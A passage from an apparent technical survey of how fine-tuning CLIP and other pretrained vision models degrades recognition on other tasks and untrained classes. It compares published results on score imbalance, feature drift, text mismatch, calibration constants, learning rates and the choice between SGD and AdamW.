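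A poor starting head can't be the whole explanation. Starting from a probed head reduced the average loss for all ten tasks, but fine-tuning on MNIST still caused a loss of 6.0 points, even though the probed head already made almost no errors on MNIST. CLIP also tends to start out worst on the narrowest and most unusual datasets, and nine tasks are too few to separate the effect of a poor starting head from that of unusual images.

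Gains on similar tasks also make some averages understate the loss. Fine-tuning on traffic signs (GTSRB), many of which show numbers, raised probe accuracy on SVHN by 16.8 points, and fine-tuning on MNIST raised it by 11.4. Without SVHN, the average Δ_LP for traffic signs would be −9.1 instead of −5.9. On Stanford Cars, the two CIFAR datasets, DTD and RESISC45, the average loss was about 6 points after fine-tuning on satellite images (EuroSAT), 12 after GTSRB, 14 after MNIST and 17 after SVHN. The loss on these five datasets was therefore roughly twice as large for traffic signs as for satellite images, although the benchmark's averages for the two are nearly equal.

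Further fine-tuning can undo some of the damage. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned one model on SVHN, then on Stanford Cars, then on RESISC45, without replaying old data. On the six small datasets outside that sequence, average probe accuracy was 87.9% with the pretrained features, 77.8% after SVHN alone, and 83.4% at the end of the sequence. RESISC45 resembles one of the six, EuroSAT, but EuroSAT had too little room for improvement to account for most of the recovery. Training on more varied photographs seems to have restored features that fine-tuning on SVHN's house numbers had damaged, or led the model to relearn them.

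### Larger models forget less

Mukhoti and colleagues also fine-tuned nine pretrained models on ImageNet and averaged Δ_LP over DTD, EuroSAT, GTSRB, RESISC45 and SVHN. Besides CLIP and DINOv2, they used FLAVA (another image-text model) and masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. DINOv2 and MAE have no text encoder, so their heads started with random weights.

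| Pretraining | Smaller model | Average Δ_LP | Larger model | Average Δ_LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | −2.9 | ViT-L/14 | −2.3 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B/14 | −2.7 | ViT-L/14 | −1.9 |
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | −5.1 | ViT-L/16 | −4.3 |

The larger model ("L" for "large") lost less in all three pairs. CLIP's ResNet-50 lost 4.0 points, its ViT-B/32 lost 3.0, and FLAVA's ViT-B/16 lost 3.9. Concept forgetting doesn't depend on training with captions, since it also occurred in DINOv2 and MAE, which are trained without them.

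The evidence about model size is consistent but limited. It comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet, one of the mildest tasks in the benchmark, and doesn't show how much size would help after fine-tuning on house numbers. All nine models also used the same training recipe, which may suit some sizes better than others. The pretraining datasets differ too, with 400 million images for CLIP, 142 million for DINOv2, 70 million for FLAVA and 1.3 million for MAE. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore don't establish whether FLAVA and MAE forget more because of their smaller datasets, their training methods or something else.

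The measured loss here also depends heavily on the choice of test datasets. The ViT-B/32 lost 3.0 points on average over these five datasets, but only 1.3 over the seven in the main benchmark, which add Stanford Cars and MNIST. Probe accuracy on MNIST could rise by little more than a point, so accuracy on Stanford Cars must have risen by about 5 points or more for the averages to differ this much. ImageNet includes several kinds of car, so this is another case of one task helping a similar one.

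### Early tests of zero-shot accuracy

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Stop Learning*, measured zero-shot accuracy directly. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on nearly 600,000 pictures of single objects, cropped from photographs in the MSCOCO dataset and divided into 80 classes such as "bicycle" and "banana". They trained one version on all the classes together and another on eight groups of ten. They also compared training the image encoder, the text encoder and both.

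Ding and colleagues tested how broad the model's abilities remained after fine-tuning, using zero-shot classification and retrieval. The classification test covered 351 ImageNet classes with 100 images each. In the retrieval test, the model matched 5,000 MSCOCO photographs with their 25,000 captions. The captions mention many of the fine-tuned classes, and the researchers kept this overlap deliberately because a good update should improve retrieval. They report that fine-tuning significantly damaged both abilities.

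They also suggest why zero-shot classification might be fragile. CLIP's training never contrasted the particular classes a user chooses, so the right caption may beat the next best by only a small margin. A head built from text, unlike a new probe, cannot widen that margin. The lemon photograph from the first section has a similarity of 0.27 to its own caption and 0.25 to the school bus caption. If the second similarity rose by slightly more than 0.02 relative to the first, the classifier would label the photograph "school bus".

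Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 separately on each of four datasets, then tested each fine-tuned model zero-shot on all four. One of the datasets, miniImageNet, is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows zero-shot accuracy after five epochs of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4 | 95.4 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
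| MNIST | 99.8 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.4 | 99.7 | 46.2 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9 | 91.6 | 98.3 | 62.6 |
| miniImageNet | 72.9 | 89.2 | 65.7 | 98.6 |

After fine-tuning on MNIST, the model did little better than guessing on the other three datasets. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on other datasets far less than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, although the two have the same number of small photographs. The main difference is that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so its labels require finer distinctions. Mukhoti and colleagues also found a smaller average drop for CIFAR-100 (Δ_ZS of −8.6) than for CIFAR-10 (−13.9).

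Fine-tuning for longer worsened recognition on other tasks and brought almost no benefit. Between 5 and 15 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 46.2% to 11.0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 slipped only from 99.7% to 99.4%, so the damage would not have been noticeable from that figure alone.

These losses are much larger than those in the later benchmark. Mukhoti and colleagues' smaller ViT-B/32 lost 2.4 points of zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ten epochs on CIFAR-10, while Zhai and colleagues' ViT-L/14 lost about 30 after five. Both teams used the same learning rate and batch size, but their optimizer settings and prompts differed. The comparison shows that a larger model won't necessarily forget less when the training procedure also changes, but it doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

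Zhai and colleagues relate their results to a theorem about "minority collapse" in a simplified classifier trained with cross-entropy, with limits on the size of its head and features. As the ratio of examples in common classes to examples in rare classes grows without limit, the head's vectors for the rare classes converge to the same vector, and the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart. A class absent from fine-tuning is the extreme case because it has no examples.

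The theorem fits the ResNet-18 experiment because that network's head still contained the old classes. It applies only loosely to CLIP. When CLIP classifies images for another task, the text encoder produces the head's vectors, so fine-tuning the image encoder alone cannot make them collapse.

### Fine-tuning on longer captions

Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of things a model recognizes when it uses captions, as pretraining did. CLIP's original captions are short and often leave out most of what an image shows, so several groups have tried to improve CLIP with detailed captions written by a language model. In *CLIP-FMoE*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on CC3M, a collection of web images, using captions from the multimodal model LLaVA. They split each long caption into several shorter ones, kept the original caption, and trained with the contrastive loss.

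Average zero-shot accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 69.6% to 66.1%, even though training changed only about 15% of the model's weights, in some layers in the later halves of the two encoders.

| Dataset | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (kinds of flower) | 79.2 | 69.6 | −9.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 69.1 | −8.8 |
| Country-211 (where a photograph was taken) | 31.9 | 25.4 | −6.5 |
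| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 31.8 | 25.8 | −5.9 |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 83.3 | 79.7 | −3.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8 | 66.4 | −3.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 93.2 | 90.2 | −3.0 |
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.9 | −2.7 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 93.1 | 91.3 | −1.7 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 65.2 | +2.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67.6 | 71.2 | +3.6 |

The same fine-tuning improved retrieval. On MSCOCO, the model ranked the right image first for 49.0% of captions, up from 36.5%, and the average of the standard retrieval scores rose from 74.0% to 81.6%. Anyone who judged CLIP's breadth by retrieval alone would have concluded that fine-tuning made it more capable in general.

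The pattern of gains and losses fits the change in captions. Captions from the web often name a flower species or a car model, while a language model is more likely to describe the colours, objects and setting. Training on these descriptions should help CLIP recognise scenes and match images to whole sentences, but it gives CLIP less practice with specific names. Tran and colleagues similarly describe the ability at risk as knowledge of keyword labels from the internet, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

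### When the image encoder stays frozen

A large multimodal model passes image features to a language model, which generates text. In LLaVA, a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 produces the features and a trained linear layer converts them into inputs for the language model. Zhai and colleagues tested such models as classifiers by prompting them with each image and a list of class names to choose from. They used GPT-3.5 to check whether the answer matched the label.

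LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version classified images much less accurately than its own image encoder did zero-shot, scoring 56.7% against 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% against 78.9% on miniImageNet. InstructBLIP, another multimodal model, beat its encoder by 5 points on CIFAR-10 but scored only 17.0% on CIFAR-100, where the encoder scored 78.9%.

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on one image dataset at a time. They either trained only the linear layer or also adapted the language model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. One epoch of training only the linear layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or miniImageNet improved accuracy on the other two, which they attribute to a better match between image features and text. With more epochs, the model started to overfit. With LoRA, accuracy on other datasets fell sharply after one epoch.

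Zhai and colleagues also scored the 13-billion-parameter version's answers by matching each one to the class name with the closest CLIP text vector. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 46.4% before fine-tuning. After three epochs on CIFAR-10, it fell to 33.1% when only the linear layer was trained and to 9.1% with LoRA. Training the linear layer on MNIST, however, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 58.2%. This is surprising because the smaller version, scored by GPT-3.5, had lost accuracy on every other dataset after the same kind of training. The scoring method, the model's size or both may explain the difference.

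Many of the errors came from the fine-tuned models' vocabulary. After LoRA fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, LLaVA called 95% of French bulldogs "dog", which is true but not the label that miniImageNet requires. It called aircraft carriers ships or airplanes. A version fine-tuned on MNIST called an airplane an 8. LLaVA's image encoder was frozen throughout, so a multimodal model can lose accuracy on other tasks even when its image features haven't changed.

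## What is lost: features, text alignment or balanced class scores

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a fine-tuned model has stopped recognising lighthouses. Its features may no longer separate lighthouses from windmills, or they may still separate the two but have moved so that they no longer match the text vectors or the old head. Alternatively, the scores of the classes in the fine-tuning data may have grown until they exceed the lighthouse score even on a photograph of a lighthouse. These problems take very different amounts of work to fix. Lost separation requires more training of the extractor, a mismatch requires a new head, and unbalanced scores require only adding a constant to some of them.

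### An example and a test for each cause

Suppose a small CLIP-like model has two features per image. Before fine-tuning, lighthouse photographs lie near (1, 0) and windmill photographs near (0, 1), and the text vectors for "lighthouse" and "windmill" are exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone then fine-tunes the image encoder on photographs of lemons and school buses.

If fine-tuning moves lighthouses and windmills into the same small region around (0.7, 0.7), the features have lost the distinction and no linear head can recover it. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned features can detect this loss. So can a nearest-class-mean classifier, which averages the features of some labelled images in each class and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. Neither method uses the old head, so if accuracy is lower than with the pretrained features, the features have become worse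 for separating the classes.

If fine-tuning instead turns the whole feature space by 90 degrees, lighthouses end up near (0, 1) and windmills near (−1, 0). The text vectors have stayed where they were, so the classifier calls every image a windmill and is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A new probe would get every image right. The sign of a mismatch is therefore a gap between probe accuracy and zero-shot accuracy that widens during fine-tuning. (Some gap usually exists beforehand, because a probe learns from labels.)

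A fine-tuned model with unbalanced class scores might give a photograph of a lighthouse 6 for "lighthouse", 4 for "windmill", 3 for "school bus" and 9 for "lemon", and so answer "lemon". It answers correctly if it can choose only between lighthouse and windmill, the classes missing from the fine-tuning data. Removing wrong options helps any model, so the fine-tuned model should be compared with the pretrained model under the same restriction.

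Training a new probe also rebalances the class scores, so the gap between probe and zero-shot accuracy can come from imbalanced scores as well as from a mismatch between image and text features. Restricting the classes the model can choose from helps to distinguish these two causes.

### Fine-tuning on half the classes

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Transfer*, described a practical case where this distinction matters. A user wants a model to recognise all its existing classes in a new domain, but has labelled images there for only some of them. A wildlife camera at a new site, for example, may photograph only a few of the local species in its first month. The original training data are usually unavailable. Tu and colleagues use "holistic transfer" to mean adapting to the new domain without losing the classes missing from the new data. They found that ordinary fine-tuning improved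 recognition of the trained classes but badly damaged recognition of the missing ones. This can be dangerous, because a classifier fine-tuned only on non-toxic plants is likely to mistake similar toxic plants for them.

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, asked which part of the model causes this loss. They used three benchmarks:

- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a random half of the classes.
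- Eight datasets from VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, with CLIP's ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on about half the classes of each. The head started as CLIP's text vectors for all the classes.
- Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product images and photographs. A ResNet-50 first learned all 65 in one style, then trained on 30 of them in another.

The table gives accuracy on images of the absent classes, before and after fine-tuning. The VTAB and Office-Home figures in the last two columns are averages over the published results for each dataset.

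| Benchmark | Model's own head, all classes allowed | Model's own head, only absent classes allowed | Nearest class mean, all classes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and Sketch | 23.8 → 3.5 | 27.1 → 46.6 | 32.5 → 50.5 |
| VTAB | 57.4 → 39.1 | 64.6 → 68.9 | 77.2 → 80.5 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 → 22.4 | 71.5 → 73.7 | 73.7 → 75.8 |

Mai and colleagues report a fall of 15 to 40 points in the first column of results, and these averages range from 18 to 43. Yet the features became more useful for identifying the absent classes, and the head became more accurate when its choices were limited to them. On EuroSAT, the fine-tuned model hardly ever chose any of the five absent kinds of landscape when the trained kinds were also options, and accuracy on the absent kinds fell from 20.3% to 1.2%. When the trained kinds were excluded, fine-tuning raised that accuracy from 32.9% to 47.5%.

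Not every case followed the averages. Nearest-class-mean accuracy on the absent classes fell in five of the sixteen cases, though by less than 1.3 points in four of them. In the fifth, Flowers102, it fell by 3.6 points and restricted accuracy fell by 2.7, so the features themselves got somewhat worse. On DTD, a texture dataset, restricted accuracy fell by 3.1 points while nearest-class-mean accuracy rose slightly, which suggests a mild mismatch between the features and the head.

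Mai and colleagues also ran tests on the iWildCam wildlife photographs, where the user has images from only the first period at a new location. Absent-class accuracy fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. Restricted accuracy also fell, from 33.9% to 27.3%, but nearest-class-mean accuracy hardly changed (32.0% to 31.8%). By the three tests, this model had both imbalance and mismatch, but its features were about as good as before. They point to seasonal change, because even photographs of the same species differed between the training and test periods.

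### How the scores become unbalanced

The cross-entropy loss gives a direct reason for the imbalance. Let v_c be the head's vector for an absent class c, and p_c(x) the probability the model gives that class on a training image x. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the vector to

v_c − η p_c(x) g(x).

No training image belongs to class c, so every training step lowers c's score on the images in the batch. Training also lowers a trained class's score on images of other classes, but raises it on images of its own class.

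The formula also suggests why the absent classes stay distinct from one another. Their vectors all move along the same direction, g(x), and the steps differ only in size. Mai and colleagues found that these vectors did move in very similar directions. On ImageNet-Sketch, an absent class's score and the highest score among the other absent classes fell together, and the difference between them persisted.

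The trained classes' vectors also grew longer, which raises their scores further, but length isn't the main problem. Scaling every vector to the same length raised absent-class accuracy only from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet variants and from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home, so the angles between head vectors and features matter as well. The fall on ImageNet-Sketch also depended on the architecture, at 18 points for the ResNet-50 and only 2.6 for a ViT-B/32.

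Conversely, a model can lose all accuracy on a class while its features stay intact, as work on machine unlearning (making a model forget chosen data) shows. Many classification heads add a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* that training without a class tends to lower its bias. They then subtracted 15 from the bias of one CIFAR-10 class in a trained ResNet-18 and changed nothing else. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to zero, and accuracy on the other nine rose slightly.

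### Adding a constant to the absent classes

Mai and colleagues counter the imbalance without changing the weights. They add the same number, γ, to the score of every absent class before choosing the class with the highest score. In the invented scores below, lemons and school buses are the trained classes.

| Photograph | Lemon | School bus | Lighthouse | Windmill | Answer with γ = 0 | Answer with γ = 4 |
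|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 | lemon | lighthouse |
| Windmill | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 | school bus | windmill |
| Lemon | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 | lemon | lemon |
| Blurred school bus | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 | school bus | school bus |

Converting the lighthouse photograph's scores to probabilities gives the two absent classes only 5% in total, but 88% of that goes to "lighthouse". Adding γ = 4 raises the lighthouse score to 10, above the lemon's 9. Any γ between 3 and 5 classifies all four photographs correctly. Above 5, the blurred bus is misclassified as a windmill, so a larger constant improves accuracy on the absent classes but lowers it on the trained ones.

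The user has no images of the absent classes with which to choose γ, so Mai and colleagues propose two ways to estimate it. In the first, the average score gap, the user takes the mean score of the trained classes other than the correct one for each training image, subtracts the mean score of the absent classes, and averages the results over the images. If the lemon and the bus are the training images, the gaps are 7 − 3.5 and 5 − 3.5, which gives γ = 2.5. This value corrects the prediction for the windmill but not for the lighthouse. In the second, pseudo cross-validation, the user treats some of the trained classes as absent, fine-tunes the pretrained model without them, and picks the γ that balances accuracy between those classes and the rest.

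Each cell below gives accuracy on the absent classes, then accuracy on all classes.

| | ImageNet-R and Sketch | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.8 / 23.6 | 57.4 / 58.3 | 65.5 / 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.5 / 43.3 | 39.1 / 62.8 | 22.4 / 53.5 |
| With γ from the average score gap | 30.5 / 55.9 | 48.2 / 66.8 | 44.9 / 65.0 |
| With γ from pseudo cross-validation | 54.0 / 57.1 | 67.8 / 57.4 | 63.1 / 72.2 |
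| With the best γ, chosen on test data | 47.6 / 60.8 | 62.8 / 69.3 | 66.9 / 72.7 |
| Tu and colleagues' training method | 23.1 / 47.5 | 43.5 / 63.8 | 66.6 / 72.0 |
| Fine-tuned on all the classes | 69.8 / 71.1 | 81.3 / 80.6 | 82.9 / 82.1 |

With the best constant, accuracy on absent classes is higher than before fine-tuning on all three benchmarks. This is strong evidence that score imbalance caused most of the loss, because adding one number could not repair damaged features. Finding that constant required test labels, however, so the method isn't yet a dependable remedy. Estimating the constant from the average score gap corrects too little on VTAB and Office-Home, while pseudo cross-validation corrects so much on VTAB that accuracy on all classes falls below that of the pretrained model. Neither estimate beats the more complex training method of Tu and colleagues on every benchmark. Even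 with the best constant, overall accuracy is 9 to 11 points lower than that of a model trained on every class.

Mai and colleagues call this correction calibration, a word that usually refers to a model's confidence. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025), for example, adjusts the confidence of a fine-tuned CLIP model according to how far its scores have moved from the original model's. This adjustment keeps the order of the classes, so it cannot restore lost accuracy.

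### Why absent classes can benefit

It is odd that features should improve for classes the model never saw in fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer linear network with features Bx. Let q_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of training image x_i. After one step on a batch of N images, the features of any other image x change by

−(η/N) Σ_i q_i (x_iᵀx).

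The features of x therefore move mostly with those of the training images it resembles. If a clip-art wolf has an inner product of 0.8 with a clip-art dog and 0.1 with a clip-art teapot, the dog's gradient counts eight times as much as the teapot's. If the change from photographs to clip art affects dogs and wolves in much the same way, a step that corrects the features of dogs for the new style will also help with wolves.

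The same update rule underlies the harm in Kumar and colleagues' linear theory, where the features of unfamiliar inputs don't move. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, the absent classes share a style with the training images, so their features move too, often in a useful direction. The formula doesn't guarantee a useful direction, which depends on the supposition about dogs and wolves. Mai and colleagues build that supposition into their illustrative toy simulation by giving each absent class exactly the same shift as one of the two trained classes.

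Their other experiments fit the explanation. When they fine-tuned on dogs, mammals or all animals in ImageNet-Sketch instead of randomly chosen classes, the absent classes gained less. Training on very few classes also reduced the gain, especially on Office-Home. Training the extractor with the head frozen was worse than training both. On Office-Home, it lowered nearest-class-mean accuracy on absent classes to 69.5%, from 73.7% for the pretrained model. Mai and colleagues suspect that the loss still rewards low scores for absent classes, and that with the head frozen, only the features can change to produce them.

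### SGD and Adam

All the main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Mai and colleagues then compared six optimizers on Office-Home, testing each with four learning rates, from ten times the optimizer's default to a hundredth of it, and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero. So that the results wouldn't depend on one choice of γ, they varied it over its whole range and measured the area under the curve of absent-class accuracy against trained-class accuracy. This area is about 0.5 for the pretrained model and 0.63 for the standard fine-tuned model.

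SGD improved on the pretrained model across the range of settings. Adam and other adaptive optimizers, which scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, did noticeably worse when the learning rate or weight decay was too high. With small enough values of both, they did about as well as SGD. Possibly, though the experiment doesn't test this, the scaling substantially changes even weights with tiny gradients, including some that matter little for the trained classes but a lot for the absent ones. The result covers only one benchmark and one architecture, but it shows that Adam may damage features that SGD preserves if its learning rate or weight decay is too high.

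### Absent classes are not other domains

The finding that fine-tuning often improves features for untrained classes seems to contradict Mukhoti and colleagues, who found that it usually made features worse for other tasks. EuroSAT allows a fairly direct comparison, because both groups fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on it. Fine-tuning on half of EuroSAT's classes raised nearest-class-mean accuracy on the other half by 9.6 points, while fine-tuning on all of them lowered probe accuracy on other datasets by 5.7 points on average. With CIFAR-100 and DTD, accuracy also rose on the held-out classes and fell on average on other datasets.

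Both results can be true. The absent EuroSAT classes are also satellite images, so learning how fields look from above helps the model recognize forests. Photographs of cars or textures share little with satellite images, but the model processes them with the same weights. By the update rule, their features change wherever they have something in common with the training images, and nothing makes that change useful for recognizing cars or textures. The smaller gains after training only on dogs or other animals also suggest that the benefit shrinks as the absent classes become less similar to the training classes, though those tests stayed within the domain of sketches.

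Differences in method limit the comparison. A nearest-class-mean classifier weights every feature equally, while a probe can be trained to ignore noisy ones. If fine-tuning only reduces the noise in one feature, the nearest-class-mean classifier may improve even though a probe would do no better. Mai and colleagues also left out SVHN, because CLIP recognises digits poorly, and did not use MNIST or traffic signs. Fine-tuning on these three tasks did the most damage in Mukhoti and colleagues' benchmark. Mai and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning is fine once the scores are corrected is therefore well supported for absent classes within the new domain, but their results provide little evidence about the rest of what CLIP can recognise.

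### Drift in the images or mismatch with the text

Adding a constant to the scores of untrained classes cannot repair the zero-shot losses across datasets either. When someone fine-tunes CLIP on digits and tests it on animals, no digit is among the possible answers, so the trained classes cannot outscore the others. The loss must come from the features, from their match with the text, or from uneven changes among the animal scores. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, zero-shot accuracy on other datasets fell far more than probe accuracy did, which suggests that the loss comes mainly from the match with the text.

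Mismatch was probably so much milder in Mai and colleagues' study because their head contained the absent classes throughout fine-tuning, so the vectors for those classes could change along with the features. In a zero-shot test on another dataset, the class vectors come from a text encoder that was not part of the fine-tuning.

Morelli and colleagues compared CLIP's image features before and after fine-tuning using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether pairs of images that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. A value of 1 means the pattern of similarities is the same, and rotating or uniformly rescaling the features doesn't change the value. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.40, so real drift is more than the simple rotation in the windmill example. But a low value doesn't prove that the features separate classes less well, because pulling each trained class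 into a tight cluster also changes the similarities and makes those classes easier to separate. The measure also doesn't involve the text encoder, so it can't show how much of the drift turns into mismatch.

Moving images closer to their captions need not improve the match between images and text. Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models*, continued CLIP's training on a small set of general captioned images. With the ordinary contrastive loss, average zero-shot accuracy over twelve datasets fell from 52.7% to 45.8%. With a loss that also kept the outputs close to those of the original model, it reached 53.1%. When the researchers added a penalty on the distance between each image and its own caption, accuracy dropped to 45.6%. They attribute this to the features becoming less evenly spread. In the extreme case,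 every image and caption would sit at the same point, and the model could not tell which caption belonged to which image.

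## Learning rate, optimizer and other training settings

The choice of starting head, learning rate, optimizer and number of epochs can double the measured damage from full fine-tuning. Three papers give results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the fine-tuned model scores 52.4% in Kumar and colleagues' paper on feature distortion, 64.0% in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), and 65.6% in Chopra and colleagues' paper. The two later papers report 77.6% for zero-shot CLIP, so the losses are about 25, 14 and 12 points. On ImageNet itself, the three fine-tuned models score within a point of each other.

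### One model, three results

The best-documented difference is how the head was initialized. Kumar and colleagues started with a random head, while Chopra and colleagues describe fine-tuning with one built from CLIP's text vectors. Kumar and colleagues also trained for ten epochs at learning rates of 0.0001 or higher.

The learning rates behind the two later figures are harder to establish. Kim and colleagues list AdamW (a common adaptive optimizer), a rate of 0.0005, batches of 512 images and ten epochs. Chopra and colleagues list a rate of 0.0002, batches of 256 and 50 epochs. But these settings are for the papers' own methods, which train small added layers or matrices and leave CLIP's weights frozen. A rate that suits a small added layer may be far too high for training all 86 million weights. Chopra and colleagues state that their baselines shared one optimization schedule. If that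 includes the 50 epochs, their baseline trained five times as long as Kumar and colleagues' model and still lost less accuracy.

Differences in scoring could also explain part of the gap on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-Sketch doesn't have this problem because it covers all 1,000 classes. The fine-tuned model scores 40.5% on it in Kumar and colleagues' paper and 45.1% in both of the others, so at least some of the difference between the papers is not due to scoring.

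Results for LP-FT support the same conclusion. Its average over ImageNet-V2, R, Sketch and A is about 60.5% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, compared with 48.1% for plain fine-tuning. In Kim and colleagues' table, the averages are 60.9% and 53.7%. The gap shrinks from about 12 points to 7, almost entirely because plain fine-tuning scores higher in the second set of results.

The two later papers may not be fully independent. Both include FLYP, a method that fine-tunes with CLIP's contrastive loss, and both report 82.6% on ImageNet, 73.0% on ImageNet-V2 and 71.4% on ImageNet-R for it. Kim and colleagues report 48.1% on Sketch and 49.6% on ImageNet-A, while Chopra and colleagues report the reverse, 49.6% on Sketch and 48.1% on ImageNet-A. Most likely, one or both groups copied the row from an earlier table and someone swapped two entries. If other baselines were also copied, the 65.6%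 may not come from Chopra and colleagues' own settings.

With the smaller ViT-B/32, the results differ even on whether fine-tuning does harm. It slightly raised the average over V2, R and Sketch in Chopra and colleagues' results but lowered it by 2.0 points in Kim and colleagues'.

Because several settings changed at once, these results don't show which one matters most. They do show that a single published figure for fine-tuning is a poor estimate of the unavoidable loss of accuracy. Better settings reduced the drop in ImageNet-R accuracy but did not eliminate it in any case.

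### The best rate is low

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner*, changed one setting at a time. They added a new head to CLIP's ViT-B/16 and trained the whole model on ImageNet with AdamW for 100 epochs, in batches of 2,048 images. A commonly used rate of 0.001 gave 82.3% accuracy. The best rates were 30 to 50 times lower:

| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
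|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

Kumar and colleagues' lowest learning rate, 0.0001, is already above the best rate here. Their model might have done better on both ImageNet and the shifted sets with a lower rate, but the comparison is only suggestive because the best rate depends on the optimizer and batch size.

Dong and colleagues also stopped using Mixup and CutMix, which blend two training images or paste part of one onto another, and halved the number of epochs. Together with a running average of the weights and lower learning rates for the early layers, these changes raised accuracy to 85.7%. They observe that all the successful changes adapt CLIP while altering its features as little as possible. This suggests that good ID accuracy and preserved features need not conflict, at least on ImageNet, which resembles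 much of what CLIP saw in pretraining. However, their main result is ID accuracy, which doesn't show how much accuracy the improved recipe keeps on ImageNet-R or other tasks.

### SGD, AdamW and the first layer

A single learning rate can be too high for one part of a network and too low for the rest. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, found an extreme case in the first layer of vision transformers. This "embedding" layer turns each patch of the image into a vector. In a ViT-B/16, it converts the 768 numbers in a patch (16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each) into another 768, using about 590,000 weights, roughly 0.7% of the model.

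The researchers fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five datasets whose test images differ in distribution from the training images: Living-17, DomainNet, a version of FMoW, Waterbirds (where the usual link between bird and background breaks) and Camelyon (tumour slides from different hospitals). Every run started with a randomly initialized head. They tried six learning rates for each method and chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on held-out in-distribution images.

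SGD with momentum was clearly worse than AdamW on the newer architectures. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets for CLIP's ViT-B/16, then average OOD accuracy over all seven models.

| Fine-tuning method | CLIP, ID | CLIP, OOD | All models, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| AdamW | 92.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 92.1 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| SGD without momentum, first layer frozen | 92.2 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

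Freezing less than 1% of the weights raised CLIP's OOD accuracy by 8 points. The average gap between probing and fine-tuning in the ten-shift experiment was smaller, at 6.9 points, though the datasets differ.

The reason is that SGD and AdamW scale their steps differently. SGD without momentum changes a weight by the learning rate times its gradient. AdamW also divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If a weight in the embedding layer has a steady gradient of 0.5 and one in a later layer has a steady gradient of 0.01, then at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD moves the first by 0.0005 and the second by 0.00001, a ratio of 50 to 1. AdamW moves both by about 0.001. With SGD, a learning rate low enough to protect the embedding layer is too low for the other layers to learn much.

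Kumar, Shen and colleagues measured the average size of the gradient in each layer before fine-tuning. In vision transformers and ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional network), the embedding layer's gradient was far larger than those of other layers. SGD also did badly on these models. On a ResNet-101, an older type of network, SGD and AdamW performed almost equally, with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies of 74.6% and 74.5%.

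When the same ResNet architecture was pretrained once with SGD and once with AdamW, only the AdamW version had an unusually large first-layer gradient, and only that version did poorly out of distribution when fine-tuned with SGD. The mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers therefore seems to matter more than the architecture. Freezing the first layer raised the average for fine-tuning with AdamW by only half a point, as one would expect if AdamW already avoids most of the problem.

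For CLIP, the damage was four times as large on OOD data as on ID data. Feature distortion is a plausible reason. When the first layer changes too much, the later layers can adjust to its new outputs on training images, but they don't learn to adjust for images unlike those.

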